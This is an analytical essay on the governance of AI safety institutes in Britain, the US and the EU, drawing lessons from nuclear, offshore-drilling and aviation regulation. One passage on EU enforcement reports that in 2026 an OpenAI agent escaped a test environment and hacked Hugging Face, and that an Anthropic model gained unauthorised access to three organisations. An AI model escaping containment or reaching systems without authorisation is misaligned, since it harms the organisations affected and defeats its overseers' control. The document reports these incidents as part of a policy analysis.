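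This arrangement has a weakness because the companies being tested would probably pay the testers. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit rating agencies, which take fees from the companies whose debt they rate and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this kind of conflict by having more public governors than industry governors on its board. This safeguard may not last, because the public governors' interests can change over time until the board no longer shares the public's priorities.

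They also argue that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and that allied governments would be reluctant to accept the verdicts of an American body paid for by American companies. The science is also immature, since models change after testing and results are often reported without their uncertainty. They therefore propose certifying a company's safety processes and continuous monitoring, and treating early test results as provisional.

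### Company money for tools but not for specifications

Nguyen and colleagues want to split the work into three functions, each with its own organisation and funding source. Specifications define what counts as "safe" and "tested". Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for testing. Evaluation is the testing itself. The table lists AISI's work next to each function.

| Function | Who would pay | Who would do it | AISI's nearest activity |
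| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specifications | Neutral funders only, with no money from AI companies | A body without industry funding | Work on international standards, which companies may join |
| Infrastructure | AI companies | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs shared AI benchmarks | Inspect, its free testing software |
| Evaluation | Not specified | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Testing models by agreement |

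It makes sense to protect specifications most strictly because they affect every later result. A company that can influence the definition of a dangerous model doesn't need to influence any single test. Its money seems safer spent on shared tools, because every evaluator can inspect them and they make results easier to compare.

The division is less clean in practice. Software for testing AI agents includes some tasks and leaves out others, so whoever builds it partly decides what testers can measure. Companies could, for example, fund the parts that measure hacking and neglect those that measure deception. The proposal leaves open who would pay the evaluators, which is the hardest part of the problem. It suggests that companies commit money and access together for several years, so that neither can "be quietly withdrawn". That would protect evaluators from sudden threats to withdraw support,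 though they might still worry about renewal.

Their plan would also set tiers of disclosure before anyone makes a sensitive finding. The public would get ratings, developers would get confidential findings, and details of dangerous abilities would stay classified. Such a rule would have made it harder to silence CAISI altogether in June, because officials could have classified the dangerous details while CAISI kept publishing ratings.

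The Alignment Project looks better by this standard than its critics might expect, because OpenAI's money does not pay for specifications or tests. But AISI handles all three functions under one management, which Nguyen and colleagues would not allow.

### The EU AI Office: enforcement, research and innovation together

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 inside its technology department. The office originally had separate units for regulation and compliance, AI safety, research in AI and robotics, innovation, and the use of AI for social benefit. It has a wider range of roles than AISI because it can investigate developers as well as support research and encourage Europeans to use AI.

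The office's regulatory work rests on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Under the act, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document how their models work, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes to it and restrict its sale. The office prepares these cases, but only the Commission can impose a fine, and a company can challenge the fine in the EU's court.

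A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the Alignment Project, chaired the groups that drafted it. Nearly a thousand participants contributed, and developers had their own workshops with the chairs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. There was good reason to consult developers, since they know what is technically feasible, but they helped shape the standard that the office now uses to judge them. Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping company money out of specifications, but that would not have prevented this, because public money paid for the process and the developers' influence came from their expertise.

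In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it evaluate risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Under these contracts the Commission chooses and pays the evaluators, whereas under the American Accord the developer hires them. The evaluators may still have other clients in the AI industry, as most organisations with the right skills do.

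Within the office, separate units handle regulation and promotion, but they share a department and political leadership. This is at most a firewall, well short of structural separation. Money is less of a problem than in Britain, because research funding goes from the EU to researchers and companies. The more likely conflict is favouritism towards European developers. If one of them won EU research money and then broke the AI Act, a severe penalty would make the Commission's earlier support look unwise.

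### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the requests the first enforcement test of the rules.

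The EU AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In the same position, AISI or CAISI would have had to negotiate for more information.

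The legal basis for this power is less secure. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers models that escape during testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it loses that argument, the office will have little authority over models before release, when AISI does much of its most useful work.

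By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Four months is too short to judge whether the office's other roles make it lenient. The requests it sent are slight evidence that it is not. But both companies are American, and investigating a European developer would better test whether the office can police an industry it also promotes. The process has been slower than the American restrictions on Anthropic's models, though the companies know which law applies and can go to court.

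### The four questions in Britain, the United States and the EU

| | UK: AISI | US: CAISI and the NSA | EU: AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The state for tests; the state, philanthropic funders and companies for the main grant programme | The state; companies hire the Accord's auditors | The EU budget |
| Who can withhold access? | Developers, sometimes at the White House's request | Developers | Developers, if they risk a fine or stay out of the EU market |
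| Who decides on a release? | The developer | The developer, unless the administration intervenes, as it did with export controls | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Who can publish? | AISI, which selects the results | Officials, who stopped CAISI's reports in June 2026 | The Commission, within rules on confidentiality |

AISI is the only one of the three known to run a grant programme with money from companies whose models it tests. Ending this funding would remove an awkward feature of the British system, but it probably would not make the institute independent, since CAISI takes no company money and has had less freedom to publish than AISI.

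The EU has the strongest power to obtain access to models, because it can fine a developer that refuses. But its powers apply most clearly to models already on the market, and AISI and CAISI often get access earlier. None of the three has a clear legal right to test a model before its release. Hassabis's proposal would eventually create that right in the United States, though the companies being tested would probably pay for the testing.

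## Nuclear power and offshore drilling: agencies split because their roles clashed

Two former American agencies show what conflicting roles do to an organisation over decades, which the AI institutes are too new to show. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power, funded research on its safety and licensed the plants, until Congress broke it up in 1974. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated safety on the rigs. The interior secretary split it up after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

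### Promoting, studying and licensing reactors

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make weapons. In 1954, fearing that the Soviet Union would master civilian nuclear power first, Congress gave the agency two more duties, to encourage a commercial industry and to protect the public from its hazards. In their official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these two duties "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency.

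The AEC's leaders cared about safety because they knew one bad accident could end the industry, but they also worried about strict rules. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

A power company needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed each application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The commissioners, who were also responsible for promoting reactors, made the final decision.

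The Fermi plant in Michigan was an early example of how this could go wrong. In 1956 the AEC granted a permit for the plant, a new type of reactor called a fast breeder, although the advisory committee had serious reservations. In October 1966 two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted after pieces of metal, installed as a safety feature, came loose and blocked the coolant. The damage stayed inside the plant.

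The commissioners could influence the regulatory staff without overruling them. In *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reprinted, J. Samuel Walker finds no direct interference in licensing cases. But the staff knew that their superiors wanted reactors built quickly, and weighed safety improvements against that aim. The advisory committee was freer to ask awkward questions because it did not issue licences.

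The regulators also had little money. In 1969 they received $9 million, or under 4%, of the $239 million the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). Their share had risen to 14% by 1974, but they still had only one laboratory, while the AEC as a whole had technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

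### What the cooling tests suggested

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core with fresh water before the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s, the AEC assumed that the containment building around the reactor would hold even if this system failed. As companies designed much larger reactors, the advisory committee began to doubt that the building would hold.

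In 1966 the committee drafted a letter calling for research and better designs. The commissioners asked it to hold the letter back, partly because the public might misunderstand it, and proposed a task force instead. The committee agreed, though some members protested. William Ergen of Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory, led the task force. Its other members came from the industry or from AEC-funded institutions. Ergen warned that this membership might make the report too optimistic.

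The task force nevertheless acknowledged that a melted core might break through the containment. The AEC published the task force's report in 1967 with a press release that left out the findings. It also removed the report's catalogue number, which made copies harder to get.

Public safety now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a working reactor. The AEC planned to test it in Idaho at a small reactor called LOFT, short for Loss-of-Fluid Tests. While engineers were building LOFT, researchers ran four smaller tests in November and December 1970. They heated a nine-inch model core with electricity, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

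The model was a poor copy of a power plant. A real core was 144 inches long, and a real plant had at least two loops of pipe that could carry coolant to it, while the model had one. Nobody had predicted the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to approve plants, though it didn't prove that emergency cooling would fail.

Scientists at Oak Ridge then reported problems with the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Industry tests had suggested that the tubes would swell by no more than 60% in an accident, but Oak Ridge found that they might swell by more than 100% and block the flow of water. Manufacturers claimed that the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but at Oak Ridge they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950.

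### The reactor developers' control of safety research

The regulators needed such tests but did not run them. Safety research belonged to the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, under Milton Shaw, whose main job was to develop the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC's chairman called the breeder "a priority national goal".

When budgets tightened in the late 1960s, Shaw moved money from safety research on existing reactors to safety research on breeders. Annual spending on existing reactors fell from more than $30 million to about $23 million. The Idaho National Laboratory, in a history of the test site, explains that the regulatory staff had no interest in developing breeders and no research budget of their own, so their needs went unmet. The staff asked for a study of reactors that could survive a meltdown even if emergency cooling failed,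 but Shaw's division ignored them.

Some of LOFT's delays had causes other than the conflict of roles. The contractor managed the project badly, and the AEC changed the purpose of the tests in 1967, which meant redesigning the reactor. Shaw also insisted on very high building standards, which were defensible but slowed construction. Walker doubts that a lack of money was the main cause of LOFT's delays, but it more clearly affected other experiments. The AEC suspended or ended several of them, and the Idaho contractor laid off researchers.

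Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulators' review of the 1970 tests, learned in 1971 how little control regulators had. Eight of the 12 researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs. The developers had dismantled the model used in the tests to make way for a better one, and had no money to reassemble it. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" Hanauer asked. An official from Shaw's division told him about the Oak Ridge results.

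The division may also have forbidden researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly. *Seventies*, an undated online history of reactor safety, reports that articles in the magazine *Science* alleged this. The account is second-hand, but the allegation fits Hanauer's experience.

The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Two members of the committee heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and the *Washington Post* reported it on 26 May 1971. Within four weeks, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the AEC issued interim rules. The rules capped the temperature of the fuel tubes at 2,300 degrees and required designers to assume that some emergency coolant would be lost. A few plants would have to cut their power by an estimated 2% to 8%.

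The commissioners wanted to move quickly because more than 50 applications were waiting, some regions were short of electricity, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor. They also believed that the technical problem was minor. The regulatory staff took it more seriously, but thought that cautious assumptions would keep existing plants safe while the research continued. The rules did tighten the requirements, excessively in Shaw's view, but the AEC had timed them to calm a political dispute.

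### 135 days of hearings

The interim rules did not calm the controversy. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called for a halt to new operating licences. In December 1971 a licensing board refused to approve the Indian Point II plant near New York because the board did not have enough information about emergency cooling.

The AEC then held public hearings, starting in January 1972, to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. A coalition of 60 citizens' groups took part, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical adviser. The union, which was not neutral, later wrote that no earlier hearing had let the public examine how the AEC made its safety policy.

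The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own experts, who disagreed in public about whether the interim rules were good enough. Some had privately expressed doubts the year before. Oak Ridge's head of nuclear safety had warned that the temperature limit might not always stop the fuel tubes from becoming brittle, and members of Hanauer's group had questioned the computer programs used to predict an accident. With everyone in one agency, the AEC had been able to present a single confident position, but the hearings let outsiders question the people behind it.

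Siess (1972), chairman of the advisory committee that had first raised the alarm, told the AEC in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that no committee member or employee should appear in person. He explained that the committee gave the public advice only in written reports that represented its consensus. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) later responded in writing to the citizens' groups' questions. Communicating only in writing and by consensus protected members from pressure but also hid their disagreements.

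While the interim rules were still in force, critics who thought them inadequate asked the AEC to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power. When the AEC refused, they sued, and they lost in 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The final rules of December 1973 made small but important changes to the interim rules. LOFT first tested emergency cooling with a nuclear core in December 1978, about seven years late. *Seventies* reports that the LOFT tests showed how cautious the rules were, which suggests that the regulatory staff had been broadly right.

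The AEC's conflicting roles delayed evidence that could have settled whether the cooling systems would work, and gave people good reason to distrust the agency when it said the problem could be solved. The AEC turned out to be right, so the conflict did not leave the country with cooling systems that were bound to fail.

### The 1974 act and a research office for the regulator

The AEC began to reform itself before Congress acted. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political and commercial battles. Dixy Lee Ray, the next chairman, took the safety research away from Shaw in 1973.

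Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both vote to split the AEC, for opposite reasons. Critics of nuclear power were by then comparing the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted one agency to develop new sources of energy and another to concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably faster.

The Energy Reorganization Act abolished the AEC. It created the Energy Research and Development Administration to develop energy technology and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). The NRC opened in January 1975.

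Under the administration's original bill, the NRC would have relied on the new development agency or outside contractors for its safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought this would only partly separate regulation from development. It wanted the NRC to have its own research staff and budget, so that the regulator could decide which questions needed an answer instead of evaluating whatever the developers had chosen to study. Congress agreed and established the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. Under *42 USC 5845*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, the office's director recommends the research the NRC needs for licensing and may report directly to the commissioners.

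The committee expected most of the 54 people who managed the AEC's reactor safety research to transfer to the office, and planned for about $53 million a year, or 42% of the NRC's operating budget. The office got no laboratories comparable to the AEC's, so experiments would still take place mostly in laboratories that the development agency had inherited. The committee wanted the NRC to have guaranteed access to them.

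This arrangement also creates a conflict, because the NRC pays for research, bases its rules on the results and then judges plants by those rules. This is a form of self-review, and a regulator may become attached to its own methods. Congress accepted that risk to avoid repeating the AEC's worse problem, which was that its regulators had been unable to get the experiments they asked for.

### What the split fixed and what it left

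After 1975 nobody responsible for developing reactors could overrule the regulators on safety. The NRC showed some independence in January 1979 by withdrawing its full endorsement of the summary of a large study that the AEC had commissioned. The summary had presented the risks of nuclear power as very small compared with those of fires, dam failures and air crashes, and critics inside and outside the NRC had argued that the data did not support it.

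Two months later, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a trickle. Regulators and critics had spent years arguing about a sudden break in the largest pipe, but this accident began with a small leak and operator error. *Seventies* adds that a similar accident had happened at a sister plant 18 months earlier, and that the manufacturer's warning never reached the operators. A presidential commission criticised both the NRC and the company.

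The split couldn't have prevented this by itself, because separating agencies removes a reason to ignore a danger but doesn't help people notice one they haven't thought of. Most of the NRC's staff had worked for the AEC and had the same ideas about which accidents mattered.

The NRC also came to depend on the industry for money. Since the early 1990s, Congress has required it to recover most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates. These companies have much less leverage than a voluntary donor because they can't refuse to pay or choose another regulator. But if the industry shrinks, fewer companies are left to cover the fees.

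Since 2024 Congress and the president have moved the NRC partway back towards its predecessor's position. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power, to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners.

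Some of this is defensible. A regulator that considers only the risks of nuclear power may keep a more harmful coal plant running. Any safety rule also involves a judgement about how much caution is justified. The NRC still doesn't build reactors or fund their development, so it has not become another AEC.

But the AEC's regulators were also supposed to balance safety against the growth of the industry, and they tended to favour growth because their superiors wanted it. A deadline and the threat of dismissal could lead the NRC to do the same. Cutting the advisory committee is the hardest change to defend, since its members were asking about core melting while the commissioners were trying to keep the subject quiet. Congress had earlier done the opposite in aviation by removing the regulator's duty to promote flying.

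### Leases, royalties and rig inspections

James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. It decided which parts of the seabed to lease, collected royalties (the government's share of what companies earned from oil and gas) and inspected offshore platforms. Royalties and lease payments brought in billions of dollars a year, making the agency one of the federal government's largest sources of revenue other than taxes.

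All three jobs depended on the same companies, but only one of the jobs could slow drilling down. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in 2011 that the agency had come to put revenue ahead of safety. Former directors told the commission that royalties had taken up most of their time. This focus could weaken oversight without anyone ordering inspectors to be lenient. The agency's inspectors and engineers did not keep up as companies moved into deeper and more dangerous water.

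The Interior Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct there, published the best-known evidence of industry ties in September 2008. It concerned a Colorado office that took some royalties in oil and gas, which it then sold. Nineteen employees, about a third of the staff, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006, two of them on at least 135 occasions. Some staff had also used drugs and had sexual relationships with people from the companies.

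A second report, published in May 2010, found that safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips, and tickets to a college football game. One inspector inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it, and found no violations. The inspector general also heard that some inspectors had let company staff fill in the inspection forms, but could not confirm it. Gifts had become much rarer after the agency dismissed a senior manager over them in 2007.

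The district manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Most of the inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Those ties could have led to regulatory capture even without the free trips.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout and the three-way split

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The gas exploded, killing 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days.

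The gifts did not cause the blowout. The royalty office had no role in rig safety, and a different district office was responsible for the well. The presidential commission mainly blamed mistakes by BP and its contractors, but it also found that the agency had required too little of them. Shortly before the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. No federal rule required the test or specified how to do it. The MMS had also excused the well from a detailed environmental study.

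Ken Salazar, then interior secretary, announced the split on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. He needed no new law because a secretary's order had created the agency. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalty collection that October. A year later the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections.

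The three agencies had their own heads, but all stayed in the Interior Department, and the leasing and safety agencies reported to the same assistant secretary. This separation kept the revenue collectors out of safety decisions but was weaker than the one Congress had given the NRC, because an interior secretary who wanted more drilling was still in charge of the safety regulators who could stop it.

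Auditors were slow to find an improvement. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the department's management of oil and gas on its list of high-risk programmes, partly because the department was reorganising while trying to carry on its ordinary work. The GAO reported in 2016 that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the safety bureau investigated incidents, checked environmental compliance and enforced its rules. In 2017 it found that the bureau had started several reforms, including an attempt to focus inspections on the riskiest facilities, but had made limited progress. In later reviews, the GAO credited the bureau with some improvement.

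These audits show that splitting an agency doesn't by itself provide experienced inspectors or good procedures, and that reorganising takes time managers could spend on both. They don't show that the split was a mistake. The government tightened its rules on well design and equipment in the same years, and a single agency might have done so more slowly.

### How far the two cases apply to an AI institute

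| | AEC, before 1975 | NRC, since 1975 | MMS, before the split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The state | The state at first; later mostly the companies, through compulsory fees | The state |
| Who can withhold access? | The reactor developers, who controlled the safety research | Companies, only by giving up a licence or breaking the law | Companies, only by breaking the rules |
| Who decides? | Commissioners who also promoted reactors | Commissioners with no reactors to develop | An agency that also raised money from drilling |
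| Who can publish? | The commissioners, who held back the test results | The NRC, which has to report serious incidents to the public | The agency, but an inspector general could publish findings about its staff |

AISI has no companies waiting for licences and collects no revenue from the models it tests, so it doesn't directly face the two strongest pressures on the nuclear and offshore drilling agencies, to approve plants quickly and to maintain royalty income. Ministers who want investment in data centres could put similar pressure on AISI, but this would be weaker than the pressure of a revenue target. A regulator with power over releases would be under pressure to approve models quickly from the start.

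The AEC's research programme is a closer match, because AISI also pays for some of the research by which it may later judge safety. But at the AEC, the people promoting the technology controlled the research, and the regulators had to ask for it. AISI's own researchers screen its grant proposals, which is more like the arrangement Congress chose for the NRC. Congress deliberately kept research and judgement together in the 1974 split, although the split is sometimes cited as a reason to separate everything. Taking all research away from AISI could leave its testers, like Hanauer in 1971, dependent on someone else's priorities for the experiments they need.

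The same history is a reason to worry about who else can influence that research. Shaw moved money to the questions that mattered most for his own programme, which delayed work on others, though he did not falsify any results. A developer that chooses which AISI projects to support could have the same effect on a smaller scale, as could a host department that is also responsible for getting civil servants to use AI. AISI could protect itself by setting aside public money for the research its testers say they need and preventing outside funders or promotional teams from redirecting it.

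In the two American cases, the public learned about the cooling tests from a newspaper and about the gifts from an inspector general, neither of which the agencies controlled. AISI's testers know things about unreleased models that a newspaper could not easily find out, so a right to publish, or an outside inspector who can read the unpublished reports, would matter more at AISI than it did at the AEC.

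AISI faces a staffing problem similar to the one at the MMS's Lake Charles office. It recruits from the companies it tests, and some of its staff will go back to them. It can't avoid this, just as the MMS couldn't avoid hiring people who had worked on oil platforms. But it can require testers to declare when they start talking to a developer about a job, and take them off that developer's models the same day.

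## Aviation: certification with manufacturers' staff, and a separate accident board

Two American aviation safety bodies rely on the companies they oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and lets manufacturers' employees do most of the checking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes alongside manufacturers but excludes them when it decides the cause.

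### The duty to promote flying

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the FAA was once responsible for both promoting an industry and keeping it safe. A 1958 law gave it both duties for civil aviation, and Congress left them together for 22 years after splitting the nuclear agency. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Officials assured the public that the airline was safe, but five weeks later it agreed with the FAA to stop flying. That October Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and made safety and security its highest priorities.

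The members of Congress who settled the wording wanted to correct a public perception and did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or its work. In the OECD's terms, they were dealing with an apparent conflict. The change was much weaker than the nuclear split because no staff moved to another agency and the FAA kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aviation.

### Checks by the manufacturer's own engineers

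A manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does before issuing a type certificate, which approves the design. To update an older model, the manufacturer applies to amend the existing certificate, and the review concentrates on the changes.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and the people who know most about a new system usually work for the company that designed it. For more than 50 years the FAA has therefore delegated some checks to these employees, as regulators in other countries also do. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how this works. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

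Until the 2000s the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it, and they dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005, it authorises a company, which chooses the employees who will act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives. The FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior.

The change saved the FAA time, because Boeing managers now filtered the representatives' questions. It also weakened the representatives' ties to the agency, and their careers now depended mainly on Boeing. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if representatives didn't make decisions as the FAA would.

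Delegation can also lead employees to review their own work. An engineer at the engine maker GE told the Senate Commerce Committee about having to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass the same tests.

One point in favour of delegation is that American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the practice was routine. The FAA was supposed to keep new or safety-critical features for its own engineers and delegate the familiar ones. This division is sensible, but it works only if the FAA can tell which features are new or safety-critical.

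### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX was an update of a 1967 design, with larger engines that affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which air met the aircraft.

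On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but many of its staff did not know how powerful the software had become, and Boeing had not told the agency about some of its tests and doubts. The table follows the House committee's account.

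| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older function, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | The milder description |
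| 2015 | A representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speed, and hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The request, which officials granted without knowing about the redesign |
| June 2016 | A representative questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Nothing |

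The simulator result was important because federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew about the result, but no rule specifically required them to pass it on. Boeing reviewed the 2016 concern, decided that MCAS did not violate any requirement and made minor adjustments. The representatives were instructed only to check whether the design complied with the rules, and those instructions might not cover a worrying fact.

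Boeing also failed to give the FAA certification documents on the redesign, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Delegation doesn't fully explain the failure, because FAA test pilots in Seattle learned of the redesign by flying the aircraft in tests and did not tell the other FAA offices that needed to know.

Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to the FAA, by name, as a new system. The statement was accurate but did not address the redesign or the simulator test. In January 2021, in an agreement that deferred a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

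### Schedules at Boeing and at the FAA

Boeing was in a hurry because its European competitor, Airbus, was already selling a more efficient aircraft, the A320neo. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one type of electronics testing to save money. It also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, so it had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant.

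In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA delegated more work to them as certification approached, going from 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (almost nine-tenths) by November 2016. It at first kept responsibility for the safety documents covering MCAS, but later delegated those too.

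*Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general on an "organizational culture driven by the demand to meet certification schedules" in the FAA office overseeing Boeing. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2019–20 survey of FAA staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey replied, so unhappy employees may be over-represented.

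### Capture, or a process that people followed?

The House committee's staff concluded that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient" and resulted from regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process was poor at assessing new technology in an old aircraft model. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. The report also found that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough.

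The committee's senior Republicans had taken a similar view of the inspector general's earlier timeline. They said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that officials had followed the process but based decisions on assumptions that needed to be reexamined.

These conclusions are compatible, but the inspector general's may be more worrying. The FAA could have replaced officials who broke the rules, but the rules themselves let Boeing decide how much attention its own software would receive, even though Boeing would lose time and money if the FAA looked closely. An honest manufacturer could have underestimated MCAS, so the occasions when managers overruled their specialists are better evidence of capture.

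In 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. That did not prevent any of this, because the FAA still needed Boeing's engineers to do its work and still measured its own performance against Boeing's schedule.

### The 2020 act and the return of some delegation

The FAA took back some of the certification work before Congress acted. According to HSToday, the agency itself decided whether the MAX's design changes complied with the rules before it cleared the redesigned plane to fly again in November 2020.

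In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new representatives and assign them advisers they can contact directly. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical features, and it may not reward its own staff for meeting certification deadlines.

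The act also allows larger fines for pressuring representatives. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million (about half an hour's gross profit at its 2018 rate) to settle two cases involving such pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

Boeing has improved since, though slowly. An expert panel required by the act made 53 recommendations in a review that the FAA published in 2024. It found that employees, including representatives, still doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The Air Current reported that the panel also credited Boeing with reorganising how it managed the representatives, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with them. Congress later added yearly training for the representatives.

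In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the representative believed the plane did not meet the standards. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that individual aircraft need before delivery, with the agency and the company issuing them in alternate weeks.

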